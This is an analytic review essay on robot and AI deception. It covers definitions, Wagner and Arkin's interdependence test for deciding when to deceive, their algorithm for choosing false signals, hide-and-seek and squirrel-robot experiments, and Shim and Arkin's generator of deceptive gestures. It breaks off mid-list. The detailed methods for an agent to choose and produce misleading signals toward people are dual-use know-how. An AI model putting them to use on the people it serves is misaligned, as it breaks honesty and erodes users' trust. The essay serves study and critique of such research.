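# How artificial agents choose to deceive: computational models and the evidence from people

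## What counts as deception by an artificial agent?

Deceptive artificial agents are robots and computer programs that mislead a person, an animal or another machine. Some decide for themselves whether to mislead, whom, and how. For example, a rescue robot might reach a woman under a collapsed building who does not know that her leg is badly crushed, and she asks whether she is all right. The robot can tell her the truth, or withhold it so that she stays calm and helps with her own rescue. Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, note that human rescuers sometimes avoid describing an injury accurately because a victim's emotional state can seriously affect her safety.

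In this field, the *deceiver* is the party that misleads and the *mark* is the party it misleads. Hiding true information is deception by omission, and showing false information is deception by commission. Shim and Arkin distinguish self-oriented deception, which is meant to benefit the robot, from other-oriented deception, which is meant to benefit the mark. They take this distinction from the psychologist Bella DePaulo's work on everyday lies.

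The prediction that machines would deceive for good reasons as well as bad ones predates most robots built to deceive. In *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, Castelfranchi predicted "purposively deceiving computers" in commerce, databases, cooperative work and teams of robots; a journal version appeared as *Artificial liars* (2000). He expected malicious agents with malicious owners, but also agents that deceive people for those people's own benefit or for some other good reason. For example, an information system might misinform an unauthorized user to protect confidential data.

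### Three definitions

Whether the rescue robot deceives the woman by merely keeping quiet depends on how deception is defined, and at least three kinds of definition are in use.

One definition of deception used in robotics comes from the study of evolution. In 1988 Bond and Robinson, writing about deceit in plants, fireflies, octopuses, chimpanzees and people, described deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Wagner and Arkin (2009) adopted this wording for a robot that had to judge when to deceive. They preferred it to definitions based on purpose, such as a game-theoretic one in which the deceiver chooses actions to manipulate beliefs and then exploits the resulting errors, because those definitions leave out the passive, unintentional deception that biologists describe. Bond and Robinson's definition requires only that the communication be false and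 tend to benefit the communicator, so a false signal that usually helps its sender still counts as deception when it fails.

Many philosophers hold that deception requires intention. James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The deceiver need not benefit, but the deception must succeed. "Deceive" is an achievement verb here, so a trick that nobody falls for is only an attempt. Later writers have amended this definition in several ways. Some add that the deceiver must cause the false belief by means of evidence. On that view, a man who drugs his friend into believing in vampires has not deceived him, but a man who convinces his friend by writing a fake book that claims to prove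 vampires exist has.

One of these amendments applies to the woman under the rubble. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted it as deception to stop someone from gaining a true belief, or even to let her go on without one. Mahon replies that keeping a person in the dark is different from deceiving her, because lacking a true belief is not the same as holding a false one. So if the woman thinks her leg is fine and the robot's silence keeps her thinking so, the case for calling it deception is strong, because she holds a false belief. The case is much weaker if she has no view about her leg.

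The third kind of definition drops intention again. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a long survey, build theirs on the theory of animal signals. A sender emits a signal *Y*. The receiver forms a belief *X* about the state of things and takes an action *A*. They classify *Y* as deceptive under three conditions:

- *A* brings the sender an actual or potential gain, now or later;
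- *A* is a reasonable response for a receiver who believes *X*;
- *X* is at odds with what the sender itself believes.

Camouflage, a bluff and a white lie pull these definitions apart.

| | False communication with a benefit | Intentional | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Yes, if a body colour counts as a communication | No, unless the intention of a designer or operator will do | Yes, if the onlooker acts on what it sees and the sender has something like a belief |
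| A large bet on a weak poker hand | Yes | Yes, if the opponent believes it; otherwise an attempt | Yes, if the opponent reasonably folds |
| A husband praises a dress he finds ugly | Not if only his wife gains | Yes, if she believes him | Only if the result serves his own objectives |

The functional definition is meant to avoid claims about what goes on in a machine's mind, but its third condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's. That condition is hard to apply to camouflage, because a moth has no belief about its own wings that anyone could check. For a robot that changes colour to match a wall, something else would have to count as the robot's belief, perhaps a stored variable for its own position.

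The white lie is the more serious problem, because the rescue robot's comforting silence closely resembles it. Taken literally, Bond and Robinson's definition excludes all deception meant to benefit others. A designer can avoid this by giving the robot the goal of keeping victims safe, so that whatever helps the woman also counts as a gain for the robot. Chen and colleagues' wording, outcomes "aligned with the system's objectives", allows this. But if every goal that a designer gives a machine defines a "benefit", the benefit condition rules out very little that the machine does on purpose.

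Leaving intention out of the definition also makes deception harder to tell from error. A language model, a program that generates text, may invent a citation because it has no access to the real one, and the invention may happen to please the user. Chen and colleagues do not call this deception. They look for three signs of more strategic behavior: the false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar contexts, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. An experimenter can test for these signs without asking about motives.

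Others reject the intention requirement because it overlooks harm. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a person who believes a social robot has emotions and cares about her has been deceived, even if nobody meant her to believe it. They are answering Sorell and Draper, who required "the intentional creation of false beliefs".

The dispute over whether a robot can intend to deceive matters less when the robot predicts how its target will react to each available signal and chooses one based on that prediction. A strict philosopher may still deny that the robot intends anything, but anyone can inspect the prediction and the choice in its program. Ward, Toni and colleagues (2024) have since described deception by AI systems in causal terms in *Honesty is the best policy*.

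### Lying is narrower than deceiving

On the traditional definition that Mahon discusses, a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Much deception does not meet all of these conditions. For example, an unmarried man who wears a wedding ring and someone who packs a bag as though for a holiday, to catch a thief, both deceive without making a statement.

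An agent can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call a palter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

Lies can also fail to deceive. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators to look for his comrade in a cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, so the guards arrest him and release the prisoner, who has lied without deceiving anyone about where his comrade was. The definitions again classify the case differently. Bond and Robinson's definition excludes it because it requires a false communication, and what the prisoner said was true. The functional definition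 seems to include it, since the guards' belief conflicted with the prisoner's own and their action got him released.

Wagner (2016), who built on his earlier work with Arkin to study robots that lie, also distinguishes lying from deception. In his account, an agent can lie if it has the language to make statements and the desire to make false ones, and the lie is deceptive if the agent is also in conflict with its partner. A comforting falsehood from a rescue robot would probably not count as deception, since the robot and the victim have the same goal.

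The traditional definition of lying requires the liar to believe that it is addressing a person, so nobody can lie to something they know is a robot. The traditional definition of deceiving is broader and covers any target that can hold beliefs. Many of the robots in this literature also mislead without words. Wagner and Arkin describe one that might leave muddy tracks to a hiding place it has not used. If the searcher follows the tracks, the robot has deceived it on all three accounts but has not lied on any of them.

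### Eight types of robot deception

In their 2013 paper on human-robot interaction (HRI), *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI*, Shim and Arkin complained that nobody had yet proposed basic definitions or metrics for robot deception. They divided it into eight types using three distinctions: whether the target is human or nonhuman, whether the deception is self-oriented or other-oriented, and whether it is physical or behavioural. Physical deception works through the robot's body and involves little mental complexity, while behavioural deception works through the robot's internal representations and what it does with them.

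A soft robot from Harvard that changes colour to match its surroundings counts as self-oriented, physical deception of a human. Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot, which tried to fool another robot, counts as self-oriented, behavioural deception of a nonhuman. The rescue robot and a rehabilitation device that shows patients less force than they are exerting, so that they push harder, both count as other-oriented, behavioural deception of a human.

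The distinction about benefit is the weakest of the three. Shim and Arkin class a robot sheepdog as other-oriented because it deceives sheep to control the flock, but the farmer is obviously the one who gains. Castelfranchi's database has the same problem, since misinforming an intruder helps whoever owns the data, not the intruder or, in any ordinary sense, the database. Dividing beneficiaries into deceiver and mark leaves out the owner, though nearly every robot has one.

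### Motive, opportunity and method

A robot that can classify deceptions still needs a way to decide whether to carry one out. Shim's *Robot Deception*, a summary of her doctoral research, breaks this decision into three questions: whether the situation gives the robot a reason to deceive (*motive*), how to produce a deceptive action (*method*), and when a particular deceptive action would achieve its purpose (*opportunity*).

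For the woman with the crushed leg, the robot's motive might be to keep her from panicking, struggling and hurting herself. The method might be to suppress a gesture of alarm or replace it with a cheerful one. The opportunity depends on details such as whether she can see her leg. If she can, a cheerful gesture won't deceive her, and she will conclude that the robot is unreliable.

The scheme resembles the means, motive and opportunity of a detective story, and Shim describes it as "inspired by criminological law", but the citations for this approach don't lead to a work of criminology. Shim and Arkin cite their own earlier work on generating deceptive actions, which cites a paper about interface design, *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013).

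The abstract by Adar and colleagues mentions "a criminology-inspired model" but does not list its parts. It describes benevolent deception as "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". Shim and Arkin narrowed this considerably. They would allow a social robot to deceive only where the deceived person benefits, and they leave out the developer's benefit.

*How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, a Pacific Standard article about the research, describes an example Adar learned about as a student. The switching hardware of early electronic telephone networks sometimes misdialled, and engineers in the 1960s let the call go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed the mistake was theirs, hung up and dialled again. This spared them an annoying message and protected the telephone company's reputation. Adar went on to collect hundreds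 of examples and looked for a line between benevolent deception and the malevolent kind, which benefits a system's owner at the user's expense.

The same article describes a fake bus stop outside a senior centre in Düsseldorf. Patients with dementia who wander off trying to get home see the sign and wait there until someone gently invites them back in. The bus stop is an example of other-oriented deception, but like the telephone switch, it makes no decisions. People settled the motive, method and opportunity beforehand, and the object only carried out the deception. The robot Shim wants has to work out all three itself, during the encounter, for a person it may never have met.

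### Three tools for the decision

The outcome matrix is one tool for finding a motive. It is a table from game theory and social psychology that lists what each party gains or loses for every pair of actions they might choose. Wagner and Arkin use the example of a military robot hiding from an enemy soldier in one of two areas. If the soldier searches the right area, he gets 18 and the robot gets 2. If he searches the wrong one, he gets 2 and the robot gets 18. The numbers have no units and stand for reward minus cost. To fill in the soldier's half of the table, the robot needs a *partner model*, a record of the features it can recognise him by, the actions open to him, and what he gains or loses from each pair of actions.

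A partner model is a modest form of *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and intends. *Robots learn deceptive behaviors from squirrels*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, explains that deceivers need this ability because they have to imagine how others will interpret their actions and react to them. Primatologists treat deception by an ape as a sign that it may have a theory of mind. The same inference is risky for machines, because camouflage takes no theory of mind and a programmer could supply the soldier's half of an outcome matrix. A fuller theory of mind would let the robot represent where the soldier believes it is, and even what he believes about its plans.

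Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. A doctor does something similar when recalling how an earlier patient took bad news and wording the next diagnosis accordingly. The agent keeps a *casebase*, in which each case holds a situation, an action and a score for how much the action benefited the mark. The agent's *selector* finds the cases nearest to the present situation and uses them to choose between truthful and deceptive actions. Shim's scheme separates motive from opportunity, but she chose this technique for both, so the agent uses the same casebase to answer both questions. The rescue-robot selector that she and Arkin built works this way. It needs no general theory of when a lie is kind, but someone must supply the scores, and a robot whose casebase holds nothing like a collapsed building has little basis for choosing an answer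 when the woman asks about her leg.

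## How can a robot work out when to deceive and which false signal to send?

*Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) describes two algorithms for the robot that hides from an enemy soldier. The first uses an outcome matrix to determine whether the situation warrants deception. If it does, the second picks from a list of false signals the one most likely to send the soldier to the wrong place.

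### Dependence and conflict

Wagner and Arkin based the yes-or-no test on Bond and Robinson's definition, with one condition for the benefit it requires and one for the falsehood. First, the deceiver's outcome must depend on what the mark does, or the deceiver couldn't benefit from changing the mark's behavior. A robot that loses nothing when soldiers find it has no reason to mislead them. Second, the two parties must be in conflict, because otherwise a true message would serve them both. This condition again rules out the rescue robot, which shares its victim's interests.

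The measures of dependence and conflict come from interdependence theory, the work of the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut. Its central claim is that people adjust their behaviour to the pattern of rewards and costs they perceive in a situation. Unlike game theory, it doesn't assume that people are rational or maximise their own outcomes. Kelley and Thibaut used it to map social situations along four dimensions: how much each party's outcome depends on the other (*interdependence*), how far the two parties' outcomes rise and fall together (*correspondence*), whether they influence each other by exchange or by coordination, and whether one has more influence than the other. The test for deception uses only interdependence and correspondence.

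Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, had already turned this map into a calculation that a robot can run. For a matrix with two actions on each side, the robot works out three quantities for itself:

- *B*, its control over its own outcome: its average outcome when it takes its first action, minus its average when it takes its second.
- *P*, its partner's control over its outcome: the same subtraction, but for the partner's two actions.
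- *J*, joint control: its average outcome when the two parties' actions match, minus its average when they don't.

It works out the same quantities for the partner, *b*, *p* and *j*. Then:

interdependence = (P² + J²) / (B² + P² + J²)

correspondence = 2(Bp + bP + Jj) / (B² + P² + J² + b² + p² + j²)

Interdependence ranges from 0, where nothing the partner does affects the robot, to 1. Correspondence ranges from −1, for pure conflict, to 1, for identical interests.

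In the example of the soldier and the two hiding areas, the robot gets 2 if the soldier searches the area where it is hiding and 18 if he searches the other. Neither area is better in itself, so *B* is 0. *P* is also 0, because neither of the soldier's choices is worse for the robot in itself. The payoffs depend only on whether the two choices match, which makes *J* −16 for the robot and 16 for the soldier. Interdependence is therefore 1 and correspondence is −1, the strongest case for deception that the formulas allow.

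The robot deceives only if interdependence is above one threshold and correspondence is below another. Wagner and Arkin set these at 0.49 and −0.33, describe them as constants that depend on the application, and give no derivation for either. Interdependence and correspondence are both ratios, so multiplying every outcome in the matrix by a thousand changes neither one, and the robot would treat a bluff over pennies the same as a bluff over its own capture. The test also doesn't account for the consequences of getting caught in a lie, unless a designer includes them in the outcomes.

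The two numbers were first used for cooperation. In the 2008 work, a simulated robot cleaned up a toxic spill while Wagner controlled another that rescued victims. When victims had to be cleaned before they could be moved, the pair rescued 18 victims over thirty trials if the autonomous robot analysed the situation, and 8 if it followed its own preference. When the robot depended on a partner it was in conflict with, the best of nine rules was a cautious one, choosing the action whose worst outcome was least bad. A robot in the same situation can instead use deception to try to change its partner's choice.

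### Five situations

Wagner and Arkin applied the test to five standard situations. All five are symmetrical, so one party's outcomes are enough to describe them. In the table, "cooperate" stands for the first action and "defect" for the second. In chicken, "cooperate" is the safe action and "defect" is the risky one.

| Situation | Both cooperate | It defects, partner cooperates | It cooperates, partner defects | Both defect | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deceive? |
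|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a party earns 4 on average by cooperating and 8 by defecting, so *B* is −4. It earns 10 on average when its partner cooperates and 2 when its partner defects, so *P* is 8. *J* is 0, so interdependence is 64/80, or 0.8. Correspondence is −0.8 because when either party defects, it gains less than the other loses.

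Most of the verdicts agree with common sense. Teammates seldom lie to each other about the game, while poker players often try to deceive each other. The verdict on the cooperative situation is right, but the explanation is wrong. Wagner and Arkin write that its interdependence is below 0.49, when it is 0.5. The error looks like a leftover from 2009, when they set the threshold at 0.66. That threshold would also have ruled out the competitive situation, which scores 0.5 too, yet they marked it as warranting deception. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 allows the competitive situation to qualify. The cooperative one now meets the interdependence condition as well, and only its correspondence of 1.0 rules it out.

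The verdicts for trust and chicken are harder to explain away, because they differ even though the two games have the same coordinates. That could not happen if the coordinates determined the verdict. The chicken matrix in the table has a correspondence of 0.2, which is above the threshold of −0.33, so its verdict should be no.

The coordinates coincide because the formula multiplies the two parties' values for joint control, *J*. In the trust situation, both parties do better on average when their actions match, so each has a *J* of 4. In chicken, both do better on average when their actions differ, so each has a *J* of −4. The product is 16 in both cases, so the coordinates don't distinguish a situation in which people want to do the same thing from one in which each hopes the other will give way.

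Wagner and Arkin's "yes/no" is based on a remark that chicken warrants deception when the risky action brings a much larger reward than the safe one. The formulas support this for other versions of the game. Suppose two cautious players get 4 each, a lone risk-taker gets 12 and leaves the other with 1, and two risk-takers get nothing. Interdependence is then 0.86 and correspondence −0.36, which meets both thresholds. So a robot can't decide whether to deceive from the name of a situation alone, because small changes in the outcomes can move it from honesty to deception.

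They offered the five verdicts as preliminary support for the idea that the algorithm picks the situations in which people deceive, but said that much better psychological evidence would be necessary. They tested no participants and compared the verdicts only with their own sense of how people behave.

### Does the test pay?

To see whether recognising such situations helps an agent, Wagner and Arkin filled 1,000 matrices with random numbers and had two simulated agents choose actions from each. In the control condition, both agents chose the action that looked most rewarding for themselves. In the other two conditions, the deceiver tested whether the matrix represented such a situation and, if it did, showed the mark a false version. The mark believed the false version every time in one condition and 80 percent of the time in the other.

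The test called for deception in 191 of the matrices, or 19.1 percent. The deceiver's average payoff was significantly higher in both deceptive conditions than in the honest one. The whole difference came from those 191 matrices, because the agents behaved identically in the rest.

Wagner and Arkin admit that the experiment may look trivial, because a deceiver that can rewrite what the mark believes ought to do better. They wanted to know how much better, and how quickly the advantage shrinks when deception sometimes fails. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing *when* to deceive. They would have needed to include an agent that deceived at every opportunity, or in 191 cases drawn at random. The simulation had no penalty for deception, so an agent that deceived whenever it stood to gain might have done just as well or better. The actions were also only labels, so no agent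 had to hide, leave tracks or persuade anyone.

### From the true matrix to the induced matrix

Deception requires both a positive result from the test and a false signal that the mark will notice and act on. The second algorithm looks for such a signal. It relies on the distinction between the *true matrix*, which holds what each party would really get, and the *induced matrix*, which holds what the mark believes it would get after the false signal. Only the deceiver knows the true matrix.

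In Wagner and Arkin's main example, a robot has decided to hide in the left one of three corridors, and a soldier is searching for it. In the true matrix, the soldier gets 10 for searching the left corridor and finding the robot, and −10 for searching the centre or right and missing it.

1. It finds the mark's action that would be worst for the deceiver. Here that is searching left.
2. It subtracts a constant from the mark's outcome for that action. With a constant of 20, searching left falls from 10 to −10.
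3. It adds a constant to the mark's outcomes for all the other actions. With 20 again, the centre and the right rise from −10 to 10. The result is the matrix that the deceiver would like the mark to believe.
4. For each false signal available, it predicts how the signal would change the mark's view of the situation, and works out the matrix that would follow.
5. It keeps the signal whose predicted matrix comes closest to the desired one.
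6. The robot sends the signal and then chooses its own action from the true matrix. The mark forms a matrix of its own, which may or may not be the one the deceiver predicted, and chooses from that.

The robot has to send its false signal before the soldier picks a corridor, since muddy tracks are no use afterward. The exact constants matter less, because any figure above 10 would have made the left corridor look worse than the others in this example. Wagner and Arkin warn only that very large constants give a matrix that none of the robot's signals could produce.

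To find the "closest" matrix in step 5, they first used the ordinary geometric distance between two matrices. This counts every cell equally, although a difference matters only if it changes what the mark does. So they switched to averaging the mark's outcomes for each action across all the places where the deceiver might be, and comparing those averages.

### Predicting what the mark will think

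Wagner and Arkin call step 4 arguably the most difficult step in deception between people, because it takes detailed knowledge of the other person and can lead to an endless regress in which the deceiver knows the tracks are fake, the mark knows that the deceiver knows, and so on. They stopped the regress at the first level by assuming that the mark takes signals at face value.

Their robot makes the prediction with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The robot's location causes a heat signature, a sound and visible tracks, each of which can appear in the left, centre or right corridor. A standard procedure called the junction tree algorithm calculates the probability of each location from a set of signals.

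In the worked example, all three signals point right. The network gives a probability of 0.931 that the robot is in the right corridor, and 0.0345 for each of the other two. These figures would follow if each signal were three times as likely to appear in the robot's own corridor as in either of the others. Three signals would then make the right corridor 27 times as likely as each of the others, which gives it a probability of 27/29, or 0.931. With the same ratio, the probability would be only 0.6 after one signal and about 0.82 after two.

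The robot then multiplies the mark's outcomes by these probabilities. Finding the robot on the right is now worth about 9.3 to the soldier, and finding it on the left about 0.3. Averaged over the possible hiding places, searching the right corridor is worth roughly 2.9 and searching either of the others roughly −3.1. A soldier who chooses the best option therefore searches the right corridor while the robot hides in the left. This doesn't fully match the desired matrix, in which the centre looked as attractive as the right, but in both cases the soldier avoids the left corridor.

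All this assumes that the mark can perceive the signals. Wagner and Arkin give the example of a robot that sees in infrared, which would not be fooled by camouflage that relies only on colour. Their main hypothesis was that a deceiver does better the more it knows about its mark.

### Hide-and-seek in simulation

They tested this with simulated robots in the three corridors. The hider chose a corridor at random and then used heat, sound or tracks to suggest a different one. The seeker could search only one corridor. There were eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision sensors, including none. Before each game the hider could ask up to three questions, such as whether the seeker had a vision sensor, and the seeker always answered truthfully. The questions stood in for what a more capable robot might learn by looking.

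With no questions, the hider escaped 78 percent of the time, and with three it escaped 95 percent of the time. A seeker that picks one of three corridors at random will miss two times in three. Seekers with no sensors, which no signal could reach, missed at that rate, about 66 percent. The hider that knew nothing about the seeker was therefore only about 12 points better off than one that sent no signal, and full knowledge added another 17.

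That is close to the highest possible score. If the program drew the eight types equally often, one seeker in eight had no sensors and would still find the hider a third of the time. A hider that fooled every other seeker would therefore score about 96 percent. So a hider with all three answers fooled practically every seeker that could notice its signal. This result depends as much on the seekers as on the hider, because the seekers believed whatever they noticed.

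Wagner and Arkin partly recognized this problem. They chose not to compare their algorithm with a rival because a good result might only reflect a weak opponent, and they presented the experiment as a study of deception rather than a measure of their robot's skill. Their statistics are not entirely clear. They report thirty runs for each number of questions, but each run presumably contained several games. Thirty games cannot produce a score of 78 or 95 percent, and the reported margins of 3 to 5 points are much too narrow for that few games.

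### Two robots and some coloured markers

The physical experiment used two Rovios, small wheeled robots with a webcam on an extendable neck. Blue, red and green markers stood along the paths to three hiding places. A robot driving past usually knocked over one or more markers, so the fallen markers indicated which path it had taken.

First the hider and the seeker separately drove to each hiding place ten times and recorded which markers fell. Their results differed; for example, the red marker fell on five of the hider's ten trips to the left but only one of the seeker's. The hider then picked a hiding place at random, set off towards a different one, knocked over the markers that suggested it was going there, and changed course once it was past them. The seeker looked at the markers, used its own records to work out the most likely hiding place, and searched there.

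Because the hider planned its signals from its own records, the deception depended on the two robots having learned roughly the same things. In Wagner and Arkin's example only the red marker has fallen, and they report that the hider would expect this to mean the centre with a probability of 0.94. That figure follows from the seeker's records, while the hider's own records give about 0.85. Both point to the centre, so the deception would have worked, but a robot can't count on its records agreeing with those of a seeker it has never met.

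The deception succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. All five failures came from driving errors. Twice the hider tried to knock over the red marker, to suggest the centre, but missed every marker. Three times it hit one that gave away its real position. In two of the successful trials it also produced the wrong signal, but the deception still worked by luck.

Georgia Tech's 2010 announcement of the work, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, reported that the hider deceived the seeker 75 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a seeker that ignored the markers and guessed would miss about 13 times in 20, and would miss 15 times or more in roughly three out of ten such experiments. The 13 trials in which the hider produced the signal it intended are more persuasive. The seeker went to the wrong place in all of them, and a guessing seeker would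 do that in only about one in 200 sets of 13 trials. Wagner and Arkin ran no trials in which the hider drove straight to its hiding place, so their results don't show how much more a false trail helped it than an honest one would have.

### What the experiments left out

Wagner and Arkin made every game a single encounter, so that neither side could learn from earlier games and the study wouldn't become a contest between learning algorithms. This also meant that the hider could lie without the seeker ceasing to believe it. A seeker that expected deception and searched anywhere except where the markers pointed would have found the hider more often. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) builds a different kind of model on the premise that one deception affects what happens afterwards, so robots need long-term objectives for deceiving and for countering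 deception.

In the Georgia Tech experiments, both the deceiver and its target were always robots or simulated agents. The university's announcement nevertheless opens with a robot deceiving an enemy soldier, and claims that the results apply to human-robot interaction because the researchers had studied deception from a general perspective. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) later tested a simulated mobile robot with people, and found that its adaptive algorithm could deceive them over repeated interactions more effectively than a random choice of deceptive strategies.

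Wagner and Arkin also supplied the matrices in the deception experiments, and they say they chose the values of 10 and −10 arbitrarily. Wagner had already described how a robot could build its own matrices in *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction* (2009). The robot looks up the stored partner model that best fits the features of whoever it has met, fills in the matrix, predicts what the partner will do, acts, and then corrects the model wherever the prediction was wrong. At first the only stored model is of the robot itself, so the robot starts by assuming that a stranger resembles it. Wagner notes that the method is vulnerable to noise. It also takes several encounters to become accurate, and a hider may get only one.

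### A robot squirrel that follows a routine

Arkin's laboratory also built a deceptive robot, modeled on the gray squirrel, that does none of this reasoning. According to Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels*, researchers from Wilkes University found that gray squirrels dig and cover phony holes to draw onlookers away from their buried nuts. In *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (2012), Shim and Arkin copied a related habit, in which a squirrel that notices a competitor visits empty caches.

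While it is alone, the robot patrols its real caches. It is more likely to visit fuller caches, and it waits at each one for one second per item. If one cache holds ten items and the other two hold one each, a robot leaving either small cache goes to the large one about nine times in ten. When its camera detects the colour that marks a competitor, the robot visits a set of empty places at random instead. When the colour disappears, it returns to patrolling its real caches.

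The competitor follows an equally simple rule. It wanders until it sees the squirrel robot, watches how long the robot stays in one spot, and raids that spot if the stay exceeds a threshold. The competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes to start pilfering in 30 simulated runs with deception, and 7.7 minutes in 30 runs without it.

Shim and Arkin, in *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (2014), repeated the contest with two real robots, two real caches and three empty ones. They ran five trials at each time limit from one minute to ten. With a limit of three minutes, the competitor found a real cache in two of five trials against the deceptive robot and in all five against the honest one. Against the deceptive robot, it succeeded in three of five trials with four minutes and in every trial with five or more, so deception delayed it by about two minutes.

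This robot has no outcome matrix or partner model. It deceives whenever it sees a competitor, without first assessing whether deception is warranted. The deception works because Shim and Arkin wrote the competitor's rule themselves, so they knew it would take a long stop as the sign of a cache. Wagner and Arkin similarly describe a camouflaged animal's knowledge of its predators as implicit.

The routine is simpler than the matrices and seems to work against a single kind of competitor with known habits. It would fail against a thief that found food by smell, and the robot would still keep visiting empty caches. Wagner and Arkin's hider could in principle notice that it faced a different kind of opponent and change its signal, and the rise from 78 to 95 percent is the best evidence that this flexibility is worth having. But it could choose only from the heat, sounds and tracks that its designers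 supplied. Even the Rovio, which learned for itself what the fallen markers meant, got the idea of driving one way and hiding another from its designers. Wagner and Arkin left open how a robot might learn to produce its own deceptive actions.

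## How does a robot turn a truthful action into deceptive ones?

Shim and Arkin gave a partial answer in 2014 with a generator, a program that makes deceptive actions out of truthful ones. It starts with the action the robot would perform if it had no reason to deceive, and changes each part into something false. The program doesn't learn, but its designers no longer have to think of every false signal in advance. In Shim's scheme, the generator supplies the method, and the selector decides which action to use.

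The generator changes only the robot's bodily actions. Shim and Arkin write a bodily action as ⟨*g*, *f*, *p*⟩, where *g* is a gesture, *f* is a facial expression and *p* is proximity, the robot's distance from the person. They left out speech for three reasons: gestures cross language barriers more easily, people expect a robot with a human shape to use its body, and body language may help people trust a robot.

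### Hiding and showing

The generator can change a part of an action by omission or by commission. Shim and Arkin based these two methods on the work of J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who argue in *Cheating* that all deception, from insects to armies, consists of hiding what is real and showing what is false.

Bell and Whaley divide hiding into three forms. *Masking* makes something blend into its background, like a polar bear in snow. *Repackaging* makes one thing look like another, like a warship disguised as a small freighter. *Dazzling* confuses an opponent who already knows the thing is there. In 1944, for example, General Patton's planners couldn't hide from the Germans that his Third Army was moving, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real.

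Showing also has three forms. A duck call *mimics* one feature of a real duck. An anglerfish *invents* a small swimming fish at the end of the filament on its head. A bird that feigns injury acts as a *decoy*, drawing a predator away from its nest.

Shim and Arkin kept the two headings but dropped the six forms. They treated omission and commission as alternatives, whereas Bell and Whaley held that showing something false always hides something real. According to the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), Whaley went further in his own classification, in which every deception both hides something and shows something.

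Whaley's view fits a robot's body well because a robot always has some posture, whereas a speaker can leave out a sentence. If a robot stands calmly when it would otherwise have cowered, it both hides its alarm and displays calm. The distinction between hiding and displaying may still matter to the people it deceives, because the National Research Council notes that people ordinarily attach more moral significance to deception by commission than by omission.

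### From one gesture to several

The robot has eight general gestures, such as pointing and waving, and seven emotional ones. Shim and Arkin left out the up-and-down hand movements people use to stress words, because these mean nothing without speech.

To deceive by omission, the generator replaces a general gesture with an idle posture and an emotional gesture with a neutral one. To deceive by commission, it replaces the gesture with its opposite from a fixed list. If the gesture has a parameter, such as a number of fingers or the location of an object, it can change the parameter instead.

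| Truthful gesture | By omission | By commission |
|---|---|---|
| Raised hand showing some number of fingers | Idle | Hidden hand, or a different number of fingers |
| Hidden hand | Idle | Raised hand |
| Pointing at an object | Idle | Pointing at another object |
| Grasping an object | Idle | Grasping another object |
| Waving | Idle | None |
| Yes | Idle | No |
| No | Idle | Yes |
| Happiness | Neutral | Sadness or disgust |
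| Sadness or disgust | Neutral | Happiness |
| Anger | Neutral | Fear |
| Fear | Neutral | Anger |
| Surprise | Neutral | None |

The generator has no rule for changing the remaining two gestures, idle and neutral. A robot whose truthful action is to stand still therefore can't use the generator to fake a wave or a show of joy.

Suppose someone asks the robot how many people are trapped in a building, and the truthful answer is three raised fingers. The robot can deceive by omission, by staying idle, or by commission, by showing a different number, which for a three-fingered hand means zero, one or two. The list of opposites adds a hidden hand, which makes five deceptive gestures. Three of them show no fingers: the idle posture, the hidden hand and the raised hand with its fingers closed. Under Shim and Arkin's rules, the idle posture is omission and the other two are commission, though the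 person who asked might see little difference between them.

In a simulated demonstration of pointing, the robot detected an apple and an orange, and the truthful action was to point at the apple. The robot could deceive by omission, by not pointing, or by commission, by pointing at the orange. The formula takes false targets only from the objects that the robot has located, so if the apple were alone on the table, the robot could deceive only by not pointing. The same rule covers grasping, but besides sending a message, a false grasp leaves the robot holding the orange.

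The rules for facial expressions are coarser. Shim and Arkin sort expressions into positive, negative and neutral. To deceive by commission, the robot picks an expression from a different group from its truthful one. To deceive by omission, it shows no emotion or keeps the expression it already had. Showing a neutral face instead of a smile therefore counts as both commission and omission.

The robot uses four distance zones adapted from the anthropologist Edward Hall: intimate (up to 60 cm), personal (75 to 120 cm), social (150 to 200 cm) and public (over 200 cm). It deceives by commission when it moves to one of the three wrong zones, and by omission when it stays where it is but should have moved.

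### Putting the parts back together

The generator now has a set of false gestures, a set of false faces and a set of false distances. It turns them into whole actions in three steps:

1. It forms every combination of one gesture, one face and one distance.
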